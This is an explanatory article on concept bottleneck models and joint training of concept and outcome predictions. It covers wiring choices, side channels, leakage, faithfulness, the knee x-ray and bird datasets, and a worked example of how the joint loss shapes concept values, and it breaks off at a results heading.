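# Joint training of concept prediction and final prediction as a built-in explanation method

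## Background: explaining a prediction through named concepts

Some neural networks learn from the same training data to predict both a final outcome, such as the severity of a disease, and a set of concepts, which are properties of the input that people have named and labelled in advance. If the network computes the outcome from its concept predictions, its developers can offer those predictions as the explanation of the outcome. Joint training means training the network on both tasks at the same time by minimizing a weighted sum of their errors.

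The usual example is grading knee x-rays for the severity of osteoarthritis, a degenerative joint disease. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to do this. Before it gives a grade, the network produces ten numbers for findings that radiologists use in grading, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. A radiologist who doubts the grade can inspect these numbers. She can also overwrite one, for instance because the supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, and see what grade the network then gives. Both uses assume that the number labelled "bone spur" tracks bone spurs, and much of the later research examines whether it does.

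### How such a network learns

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a fixed non-linear function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer. Each number in a layer's output comes from one unit.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight were changed slightly on its own. A training program computes the gradient, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

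For a yes/no property, the network first produces a logit, a score that can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit z into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 about 0.88, and a logit of −2 about 0.12. A concept value is the number the model assigns to one concept for one input. It is soft if it is a logit or a probability, and hard if the model rounds it to 0 or 1.

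Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into one with concepts by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss term that penalises differences between each unit's value and its concept's label. This layer is the concept layer, and everything after it is the outcome head, which turns the concept values into the final prediction. The labels are needed only during training; afterwards, the network's only input is the x-ray.

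Researchers trained networks on several outputs at once long before they used the practice for explanation. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) described networks that learn related tasks in parallel through a shared hidden layer (a layer between input and output), so that each task can use features learned for the others. One example used a database of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 30 basic measurements from before admission and 35 laboratory results that doctors usually obtain only afterwards. A network meant to help decide whom to admit cannot take the laboratory results as inputs, so Caruana made them extra outputs. Predicting them was an auxiliary task, one whose only purpose is to improve the main prediction, and the network made fewer errors in picking out low-risk patients. Caruana was interested in accuracy and expressly set aside the question of whether anyone can understand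 what the network has learned.

The pneumonia network's predicted laboratory results are a poor explanation of its risk score. The network computes both from the shared layer, so overwriting a predicted blood count does not change the risk score. The knee network instead predicts the concepts from the x-ray and then uses them to predict the grade.

### From attributes to concept bottlenecks

Computer vision had chained models of this kind by 2009, when the concepts were called "attributes". In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as gender, hair colour and eyeglasses. A final classifier then compared the 65 scores for two photographs to predict whether they showed the same person. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions, this cut the best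 previous error rate by 23.92%. Labelling was the slow part, since every attribute needed at least 1,000 examples. The team spent a month collecting over 125,000 confirmed labels through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used an attribute layer to recognise kinds of animal that were absent from the training images. They assembled over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table of 85 attributes. Given a new animal's description in terms of those attributes, the system could look for a match without further training.

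End-to-end networks, which learn to predict the answer directly from pixels without a named intermediate step, soon became more accurate than both lines of work. On the face benchmark, *DeepFace* (2014) reached 97.35% with learned representations. According to Koh and colleagues, the belief that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable in terms of concepts dates from this period.

End-to-end networks do not explain their predictions, and a large literature covers methods for explaining them after training. LIME, one of the best-known methods, hides random parts of an input, runs the trained model on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, whose coefficients serve as the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It measures how much the prediction changes when one feature is added to a set of others, and takes a weighted average over all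 such sets. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice SHAP samples them. In the survey *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) note that LIME's repeated calls to the original model take a lot of computation. They also doubt that a linear fit around one input holds for inputs further away.

Concept probes are closer to the radiologist's vocabulary. A researcher collects examples with and without a concept, records how one layer of the trained network responds to them, and trains a small classifier, usually linear, to tell the two groups apart from those responses. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) says that nearly all after-the-fact methods that start from labelled concepts are based on such linear models. A probe can detect only what the network learned. When Koh and colleagues probed standard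 networks in 2020, the probes got 9% of bird concepts wrong, against 3% for networks trained on the concepts from the start. On knee x-rays, the probes' average correlation with the true grades was 0.72, against 0.84 for the concept-trained networks. Even an accurate probe gives no obvious way to change one concept inside the network and see how the prediction changes.

The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. Ras and colleagues call such methods intrinsic and divide them into two families, attention and joint training. In attention, the network computes weights over parts of its input, and a user can display those weights. In joint training, which they define broadly, the developer adds an explanation task to the original task and trains the two together. The added task may be to write a justification in words, to tie internal features to concepts that people understand,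 or to learn prototypes against which the model compares new inputs. Concept prediction fits the second of these descriptions, although Koh and colleagues' paper is not among the survey's examples. A later survey, *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), also names joint training as a route to built-in interpretability. The definition does not require the answer to depend on the explanation, so it includes a network that prints a fluent justification beside its diagnosis even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on that justification.

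Koh and colleagues gave the old attribute idea its present name with a narrower design, the concept bottleneck model, which computes its final prediction only from its concept layer. Their results also largely answered the complaint about accuracy. On the knee x-rays, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 on a four-level scale, slightly lower than a standard network's 0.441. On bird photographs, it misidentified 19.9% of the test images, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

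### Two parts of faithfulness

An explanation can convince people and still misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Similarly, a radiologist's approval of a list of concepts is no evidence that the list is faithful, because she is judging whether it makes medical sense. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that built-in explanations are faithful. Attention was considered inherently interpretable until tests raised doubts that its weights reflected the model's reasoning.

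An explanation made of concepts is faithful when the prediction depends on the concept values and those values carry the information their names describe and nothing else. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version of both conditions. For the first, it requires that no other feature of the input add information about the outcome once the concepts are known. For the second, it requires a sound translation between the model's terms and the user's, meaning that any case of a concept for the model must also be a case of that concept for the user.

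A chained design makes the prediction depend on the input only through the named concepts. If g is the part of the network that turns an x-ray x into concept values and f is the outcome head, the prediction is f(g(x)). Two x-rays with identical concept values therefore receive identical grades, even if they differ in other ways. A side channel, a second path from the input to the prediction that bypasses the named concepts, would break this guarantee.

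However, the equation does not specify what information g puts into the concept values. Suppose two knees have the same bone spurs, but the network gives them concept values of 0.81 and 0.93. If the difference reflects how badly worn the joint looks overall, the outcome head can learn to use it, and the grade will depend on something that the label "bone spur" does not cover. Leakage is information in a concept value that goes beyond the concept itself and that the outcome head can use. The grade is still computed entirely from the concept layer, so checking the model's architecture would not reveal leakage.

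Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe another failure, which can occur even when the final answer uses only the concept scores. A network may score "curved beak" by picking up on cues to the species as a whole, without using the beak. The score will often be right, since birds of that species do have curved beaks, but it will mislead anyone who thinks it describes what is visible in the photograph. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that a "linearity problem" makes recent models bypass the bottleneck entirely, and they insert a non-linear layer between the concepts and the classifier to prevent this.

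Koh and colleagues checked how well predicted concepts matched the true ones by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data. They conceded that a model relying on spurious correlations could still score well if the held-out data contained the same correlations. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable for any method, and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or regions of the input.

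### The knee and bird datasets

Two datasets recur throughout the research, and they differ in ways that affect what an experiment on them can establish.

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which followed people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. The outcome is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity. The ten concepts are also grades. Four are for bone spurs and four for sclerosis (hardening of the bone) at different places in the knee, and two are for joint space narrowing. Radiologists labelled each x-ray individually, so two knees with the same overall grade can have different concept labels.

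Except for joint space narrowing, the Initiative assessed these findings only in participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues assumed the findings were absent in everyone else and entered zero. The concepts then could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades, which left four levels. They also dropped eight rarer findings, such as cysts, because there were too few positive examples to learn from.

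The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds marked 312 yes/no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. These labels are noisy, since one worker might call a belly red and another reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote, and most later work has used this version.

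The vote removed noise, but it also meant that the labels no longer depended on what each photograph shows. A photograph of a crow with its wings out of view is still labelled "black wings", so a network that recognises the species can get all 112 concepts right without finding any of them in the picture. Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels with the original annotations and found that they agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% when the comparison was limited to the annotations of which the workers were most certain.

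Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the species from the original annotations alone, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. They treat this figure as a reference point rather than an upper limit, because noise in the annotations lowers it and a photograph can show differences of degree that a yes/no label loses. Widely used concept models nevertheless predict the species correctly in more than 70% of cases.

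## How the concept outputs connect to the final prediction

A network can detect bone spurs accurately and still grade the knee without using them. Whether "bone spur" counts as a reason for the grade depends on which parts of the network feed into which others. In the equations below, x is the input, ĉ is the list of predicted concept values, and ŷ is the final prediction.

### Parallel outputs

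In the simplest wiring, shared layers s turn the input into a list of internal features h, and two separate heads, a and b, read that list:

h = s(x),  ĉ = a(h),  ŷ = b(h)

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, used this arrangement to produce explanations. Each training example held an input, the correct answer and an explanation based on human judgement, and the network learned to predict the answer and the explanation from the input. One test used 476 molecules, each described by about 5,000 chemical features. The answer was how pleasant the molecule smells, and the explanation was 19 other ratings, such as sour, musky and burnt. Another test used images of skin lesions. The answer was one of three diagnoses, and the explanation was one of 47 groups into which a non-expert had sorted the images. The lesion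 network had shared image-processing layers and a separate head for each output, and it was trained to minimise the answer loss plus λ times the explanation loss. Codella and colleagues conclude that networks can learn such explanations reliably, and that in some cases the extra task makes the answers more accurate.

Codella and colleagues scored a predicted explanation the same way they scored an answer, by comparing it with the one in the data. This doesn't measure whether the explanation affects the answer. As in Caruana's pneumonia network, it has no effect, because the equation for ŷ contains h but not ĉ. Overwriting a molecule's predicted "burnt" rating therefore leaves its predicted pleasantness unchanged. The two outputs can also contradict each other. Every group of lesions belongs to a single diagnosis, but the network can place an image in a melanoma group and still diagnose a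 harmless mole.

The concepts have some influence during training, because the concept loss changes the shared layers that the answer head reads. But this doesn't show that one patient's bone spur affected her grade. With parallel outputs, a developer can claim that the network found a bone spur and that it graded the knee as severe, but the wiring doesn't support the claim that it gave that grade because of the spur. However, the parallel network that Koh and colleagues trained made fewer errors on the bird photographs than any of their chained networks.

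### A chain through the concept layer

A concept bottleneck model connects the two predictions in sequence:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

To edit concept j, a user replaces the predicted value ĉⱼ with a chosen value cⱼ and runs the outcome head again to compute f(ĉ₁, …, cⱼ, …, ĉₖ). The other inputs to f stay the same, so any change in the prediction comes from that one value. This supports explanations of the form "if the model had not predicted that the joint space was too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis".

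Changing a concept value shows how the model's prediction depends on that concept, not how the disease does. Koh and colleagues imagine a case where swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. A model may still use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting a wrong swelling value may still improve the prediction. But reducing the patient's swelling wouldn't change her arthritis.

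How easily a person can follow the step from concepts to answer depends on the form of f. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) distinguishes two properties. A prediction has "representation interpretability" if the model derives it only from quantities people can interpret. A model has "functional interpretability" if it combines those quantities in a way people can read, for example with a linear layer, logic rules or a small decision tree. Every chain has representation interpretability as long as its concept values are free of leakage. Koh and colleagues' bird model also has functional interpretability because its outcome head is a single linear layer, but their knee model does not because its head is a small three-layer network.

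A user who edits one value at a time may have to correct related values separately. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the colours of a bird's breast and underparts usually go together. An ordinary chain doesn't adjust one when a user corrects the other.

A bigger problem is that the named concepts may not contain enough information to determine the answer. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, show this with small pictures of clothing and eight broad concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". A T-shirt, a pullover and a shirt are all tops, so a classifier that received the true concepts could name the garment only 60% of the time. A standard network working from the picture managed 92.7%. Their own chain, in which the developer specifies which concepts may influence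 which garments, reached 57.1%. With a side channel added, it reached 92.4%. (An ordinary chain with soft concept values scored 91.2% with no side channel at all. The eight concepts cannot account for that, so its concept values must have leaked.)

### Side channels and unlabelled units

A side channel gives the outcome head a second source of information, z, which the network also computes from the input:

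ĉ = g(x),  z = r(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ, z)

The equation is the same when a developer adds unlabeled units to the concept layer. Researchers call this version a hybrid model and often call z the "residual".

A user can still overwrite the bone spur value, but this doesn't change z, which the network computed from an x-ray that shows the spur. Suppose the score for severe arthritis is 0.2 times the bone spur value plus 2 times z, and z rises whenever a spur is visible. Setting the bone spur value from 1 to 0 lowers the score by only 0.2. A radiologist would conclude that bone spurs hardly matter to this model, even though they matter a great deal through z. This is why Koh and colleagues say that nobody can intervene on a single concept in isolation in a model with a side channel.

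Experiments have found the effect in trained models. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found that correcting concepts in hybrid models trained on bird and face images had little effect on the accuracy of the final predictions. Marcou and colleagues tested side channels of 20 and 500 unlabelled units, keeping only 22 of the 112 bird concepts so that the model needed other information. With 20 units, final accuracy rose as they corrected more concepts. With 500, it barely changed. The models predicted the concepts about equally well in both cases, so someone who checked only concept accuracy would have missed the difference.

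To remedy this, Marcou and colleagues treat the concept logits and the unlabelled logits as draws from one joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariance describes which of them vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the model recalculates the unlabelled units to match. They also add a loss term that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts have been corrected. With that term, the model with 500 unlabelled units responded to corrections about as well as the one with 20. The 20-unit version identified 68.2% of the birds before any correction, against 49.0% for a comparable model without a side channel, and over 90% once every concept was correct. The drawback is that editing one concept now changes other concepts and the unlabelled units by design.

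A side channel can also be easy to read. Debot and Marra discuss a model that generates a logic rule for each input and then applies it to the concepts. For one input, the rule might be "the answer is yes if concepts 1 to 5 are all present". The model could equally have generated the rule "the answer is yes", in which case the concepts would not have affected the decision. Debot and Marra count the rule as a side channel because an ordinary neural network picks it.

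### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra propose a test that works for all these designs. They run the model once as usual and once in what they call bottleneck mode, with z replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two runs give the same answer:

SIS = P(answer with z = answer without z)

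A score of 1 means that removing the side channel never changes the answer. Low scores are harder to interpret, because two predictions on a yes/no question will often agree by chance. The estimate is also less precise than the paper's worked example suggests. With 1,000 test inputs, the bound the paper uses gives a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points either way, not 2.

Debot and Marra applied the score to five designs on two datasets. One was CelebA, which contains celebrity faces labelled with attributes such as blond hair. In the other, each input is a pair of handwritten digits, the concepts are the two digits, and the answer is their sum. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digits, where a sufficiently flexible outcome head needs only the concepts. Leakage through soft values can't explain the result, because they used hard concept values and stopped the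 outcome loss from altering the concept predictor. The models used the side channel because nothing in their training discouraged it.

Models sometimes rely on a side channel because the outcome head is too simple. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two values can express that, but a side channel can compute "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and a linear head can then add the two. All the information in z is about the named concepts, yet a person reading the weights sees only unnamed units. Choosing a linear head for readability can therefore hide how the model combines the concepts. On the digit task, models with simple heads either depended wholly on the side channel and were accurate, or did not depend on it and were very inaccurate.

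Debot and Marra also turn the score into a training penalty by adding a loss term for the distance between the predictions with and without z. On CelebA, they compared two models with linear heads that predict whether a face looks young. Many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed units in the model trained without the penalty. With the penalty, the large weights moved to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy was 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it.

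Kalampalikis and colleagues use a different measure, which divides the credit for the model's accuracy between the two channels:

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_z)

Here φ_c and φ_z are the importance of the concepts and of the side channel, calculated with SAGE, a method that applies Shapley values to a model's performance over a whole dataset. With only two channels to compare, the calculation takes little compute. To raise the score, Kalampalikis and colleagues switch off the entire side channel at random during training, so the outcome head has to learn to predict without it. Models trained with almost no such switching fell below the researchers' required minimum of 0.5. On the clothing pictures, the trained side channel worked roughly as its designers hoped. Its units stayed nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts are enough to tell apart, but varied for T-shirts and shirts,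 which have to be distinguished some other way.

A threshold of 0.5 is still lenient, because it lets the side channel receive almost half the credit. Debot and Marra argue that encouraging a model to use its concepts is a weaker aim than discouraging it from using anything else. In their test on CelebA, random switching-off raised their score less than their own penalty did.

### Concept embeddings

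Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted the extra capacity of a hybrid model without its indifference to corrections. Their concept embedding model represents each concept by vectors, or lists of numbers, in place of a single value. For concept i, the network computes one vector for the case where the concept is present, vᵢ⁺, and one for the case where it is absent, vᵢ⁻. From the two together it predicts the probability pᵢ that the concept is present, and it mixes them accordingly:

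vᵢ = pᵢ·vᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)·vᵢ⁻

The outcome head, a linear layer in the original paper, takes the concatenated mixed vectors of all the concepts as input. Users see the concept probabilities and can correct them. If the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows the wings are white, she can set the probability to 1, and the head then receives vᵢ⁺ instead of a mixture dominated by vᵢ⁻.

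The network trains jointly on the concept and outcome losses, and it also practises being corrected. For each concept in each training example, with probability 0.25, the program replaces the predicted pᵢ with the true label cᵢ, so that

vᵢ = cᵢ·vᵢ⁺ + (1 − cᵢ)·vᵢ⁻

When the label is 1, the second term vanishes and the outcome loss adjusts only the "present" vector; when it is 0, the loss adjusts only the "absent" one. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this RandInt, for random interventions. Models trained with RandInt gained more from later corrections than the same models trained without it, and both responded far better to corrections than hybrid models with equally wide concept layers. On a CelebA task with only six labelled concepts and 256 classes, the embedding model was also about 5 points more accurate than a network trained without concepts.

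Both vectors come from the input, however, so the same edit can have different effects in different photographs. In a chain with a linear head, switching "white wings" from 0 to 1 adds that concept's weight to a species' score, which is the same amount in every photograph. In an embedding model, the switch adds wᵢ·(vᵢ⁺ − vᵢ⁻), where wᵢ is the head's weights on this concept's vector. White wings could therefore raise a species' score in one photograph and lower it in another. Two photographs with identical concept probabilities can also receive different predictions, which cannot happen in a chain that predicts from those probabilities alone.

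Researchers disagree about whether this is still a bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that all the information passes through the concepts, because the concept labels supervise each whole vector. Debot and Marra class the vectors as a side channel, since the labels give a meaning to the probability but not to the numbers in the vectors. The original paper gives some support to the second view. Among photographs with white wings, the "white wings" vectors of birds of the same species lay close together, so the vectors contained something about the species as well as the wings. Kalampalikis and colleagues cite work suggesting that leakage is inherent in models of this kind. The random interventions train the model to respond to corrections, which is useful to an expert working with it, but they don't remove the other information from the vectors.

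### An early answer as an extra task

Coop-CBM, which Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, introduced, combines the parallel wiring with the chain. Shared layers feed a concept head and, beside it, a head that makes an early prediction of the answer, y′. The final prediction still comes from the concepts alone:

h = s(x),  ĉ = a(h),  y′ = b(h),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

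Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, for the concepts, the early answer and the final answer. The early answer is an auxiliary task that reverses Caruana's approach, since predicting the outcome helps the network learn the intermediate findings. Because f does not take y′ as input, a developer can remove the early head after training and keep an ordinary chain in which users can edit each concept separately.

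In tests on birds by Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, Coop-CBM identified 83.6% correctly, compared with 80.1% for a jointly trained chain and 82.3% for a standard network. They attribute the gain to concept predictions that hold more information about the answer. The network may recognise the concepts better, or there may be leakage, because both heads read the same features and the early answer pushes those features towards the species. They also report high concept accuracy, but this doesn't show which explanation is right because the concept labels are species-level.

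### Concept layers in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and no list of concepts is long enough to determine every token. Developers who add a concept layer therefore also add a side channel to carry the remaining information.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents one model for classifying text and another for generating it. The classifier learns its concept layer first and its linear outcome head afterwards, whereas the generator is trained jointly. The generator adds a small concept layer and a parallel layer of unlabelled units to Llama 3 8B, an existing model with eight billion parameters. A linear layer uses the outputs of both to score every possible next token. For news articles, the concepts were the topics world, sport, business and technology.

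Sun and colleagues used adversarial training to keep topic information out of the unlabelled units. They trained a small classifier to guess the topic from those units, and trained the units to keep its guesses at chance. To test whether the concept layer could steer the model, they set one topic's value to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write, and had a separate classifier judge the topic of the result. The text matched the chosen topic 85% of the time, against 52% for a model trained without the adversarial step. On an encyclopaedia dataset with 14 categories, the figures were 76% and 21%. Both models recognised the topic of existing text equally well, with about 94% accuracy on the news articles. As in Marcou and colleagues' bird experiment, accurate concept predictions did not guarantee that the output depended on them.

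The adversarial step reduced fluency only slightly on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, short film reviews, perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text) roughly doubled, from 59 to 116. Even when steering works, four topic values explain only what an article is about, and the choice of words within the topic still comes largely from the unlabelled units.

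Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, has a far larger set of concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes about 33,000 labelled concepts, about 100,000 "discovered" ones that the model learned without labels, and a residual for whatever is left. The model adds up these three parts, k, u and ε, before a linear layer scores the tokens. With W_y as that layer's weights for token y, the score is

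score(y) = W_y·k + W_y·u + W_y·ε

Each concept's contribution to a score is therefore exact, without the sampling or approximation that SHAP and LIME require. According to Guide Labs, over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concepts rather than the residual. That figure includes the discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much the 33,000 labelled ones contribute. Exact contributions also don't guarantee that a concept can be isolated. If a user suppresses a labelled concept, the discovered ones may still contribute the same information.

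*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) compared models of many sizes, trained with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer caused a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale. In larger models, more of the prediction came through the concepts and less through the residual. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

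The table sets the wirings side by side.

| Wiring | Does the answer depend on the concepts? | Can a user edit one concept alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel outputs | No | Yes, but the answer never changes |
| Chain | Yes, entirely | Yes |
| Chain with a side channel or unlabelled units | Partly; the share varies and needs measuring | No, the side channel may still carry the concept |
| Concept embeddings | Yes, but through vectors that also carry other information | Only partly; the effect differs from input to input |
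| Coop-CBM | Yes, entirely | Yes |
| Language model with a concept layer | Partly, as with any side channel | No, unlabelled parts may still carry the concept |

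## The joint loss and its effect on the concept values

In a chain, the final prediction depends on the concept values, but the training procedure determines what those values contain. Joint training adjusts both the concept predictor and the outcome head to reduce errors in the final prediction. This can make the final predictions more accurate, but it can also give a concept a value that its label does not justify.

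### The loss and its limits

For one training example with input x, concept labels c₁, …, cₖ and correct answer y, the joint loss is

L = L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_c(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The term L_y measures the error of the final prediction, L_c measures the error of a single concept value gⱼ(x), and Σⱼ adds up the errors of all the concepts. Training minimises the total over all training examples. For yes/no labels, both terms are usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. A probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. For the graded labels on the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used the squared difference between prediction and label.

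The concept weight λ sets how much a change in a concept's loss counts relative to an equal change in the answer loss. At λ = 1, lowering one concept's loss by 0.1 reduces the joint loss as much as lowering the answer loss by 0.1. At λ = 0.01, the concept loss has to fall by 10 to offset a rise of 0.1 in the answer loss. Belém, Balayan and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability*, instead multiply the answer loss by α and the concept loss by 1 − α. Dividing by α gives the loss above with λ = (1 − α)/α, so α = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1.

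At λ = 0, the joint loss does not train the units of the concept layer to match their labels. The model is then an ordinary network with a layer that has one unit per concept. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) calls it a "black-box model". A developer could still print the concept names beside the units, but the names would not describe what the units represent.

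At the other extreme, λ is very large. Dividing the whole loss by λ leaves the best solution unchanged but shrinks the weight of the answer loss to almost nothing. The concept predictor then learns from the concept labels alone, and the outcome head learns to predict the answer from whatever concept values it receives. This is sequential training, which Koh and colleagues therefore describe as the limit λ → ∞. In practice, joint training with a large λ can behave differently. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found that at weights of about 10 and above, training could favor the concepts so heavily that their models learned the answer poorly. They conclude that each type of model has a usable range of λ, and that values above or below it cause problems.

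### Training the two parts separately

Independent and sequential training both start by fitting the concept predictor to the concept labels:

g minimises Σⱼ L_c(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

They differ in what the outcome head learns from:

independent: f minimises L_y(f(c), y)
sequential: f minimises L_y(f(g(x)), y), with g held fixed

Suppose the concept predictor often misses sclerosis on knee x-rays. An independently trained head learns from the radiologists' labels, so it relies on sclerosis as though the finding were always correct, and the predictor's mistakes carry over into the grade. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* describes this as a mismatch between training and testing. A sequentially trained head learns from the faulty predictions and can give sclerosis less weight. Joint training can also change how the network computes the sclerosis value.

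In both separate schemes, errors in the final answer never affect how g is trained. A sequential head can still use extra information that the predicted values happen to contain, but the answer loss cannot train g to add more.

### Two pulls on each concept value

The gradient of the joint loss at the concept layer shows what changes when the answer loss does reach g. Because the loss is a sum, its gradient is one too:

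∂L/∂ĉⱼ = ∂L_y/∂ĉⱼ + λ ∂L_c/∂ĉⱼ

In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) wrote out this sum for a fraud detection network, weighting the two terms equally.

The terms become concrete for a yes/no answer and a linear head that reads logits. Let ℓⱼ be the logit of concept j, pⱼ = σ(ℓⱼ) its probability, wⱼ the weight the head gives it, and q the predicted probability that the answer is yes. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the label. The head multiplies ℓⱼ by wⱼ, so the answer's derivative picks up the same factor:

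∂L/∂ℓⱼ = wⱼ(q − y) + λ(pⱼ − cⱼ)

Training moves ℓⱼ in the direction opposite to the gradient. The term with λ pulls the concept value towards its label, more strongly the further apart they are. The term with wⱼ, which does not contain the concept's label, pulls the value in whichever direction makes the correct answer more probable.

Often the pulls agree. If a knee has a bone spur and severe arthritis, and the head treats spurs as a sign of severity, both push the bone spur value up. They conflict when a knee has severe arthritis but no spur. Take a model with this one concept and a fixed head that predicts severe arthritis with probability σ(2ℓ), so w = 2. For a knee with c = 0 and y = 1, the gradient is

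2(σ(2ℓ) − 1) + λσ(ℓ)

and the pulls balance where

λσ(ℓ) = 2(1 − σ(2ℓ))

With λ = 1, the solution is ℓ ≈ 0.42. The concept probability is σ(0.42) ≈ 0.60, the predicted probability of severe arthritis is σ(0.84) ≈ 0.70, and both sides of the equation equal about 0.60. With λ = 10, the solution is ℓ ≈ −1.45. The concept probability is then about 0.19 and the probability of severe arthritis about 0.05, which makes both sides about 1.90. Other weights give other balance points:

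| Concept weight λ | Probability of a bone spur (label: absent) | Probability of severe arthritis (label: severe) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

The model predicts a bone spur that isn't there when λ is below 2, because doing so helps it predict the correct grade. Above λ = 2, it classifies the spur as absent, which a test of concept accuracy counts as correct, but the concept value is still not zero. For large λ, it is roughly 2/λ.

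Suppose a second knee is identical to this one, with no bone spur, but does not have severe arthritis, so c = 0 and y = 0. Its gradient is 2σ(2ℓ) + λσ(ℓ), which is positive for every ℓ. Both terms of the loss therefore push the logit down without limit, and the concept probability approaches 0. Suppose training stops when the second knee's logit has reached −5, a probability of 0.007. At λ = 10, the first knee's bone spur probability is 0.19. Both knees are correctly classified as having no bone spur, but the difference between their probabilities reveals which one has severe arthritis.

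The fixed head in the example gives both knees a low probability of severe arthritis, so it makes poor use of this gap. In joint training, however, the head is trained too, and adding a constant is enough to separate the two knees. A head that computes σ(2ℓ + 6.45) gives the severe knee a probability of 0.97 and its twin 0.03.

For simplicity, the example lets each knee's logit move freely and fixes w at 2. A real network computes all the logits with shared weights and can separate the twins only if their x-rays differ in some way related to severity. The weights of its head can also grow during training. At the balance point, the concept probability can differ from its label by at most |w|/λ, so a larger λ lowers this limit and a larger |w| raises it.

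Parisini and colleagues produced a similar pattern in networks trained on artificial data. The data had two concepts, and the answer was yes if either was present. An input without concept 1 could therefore have either answer, depending on concept 2. In a jointly trained model with λ = 1, the values for concept 1 partly separated according to the answer. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the answer's than the concept's. The λ = 1 model had essentially the same concept accuracy as an independently trained model with hard values, in which no such separation can reach the head.

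### Results on knees and birds

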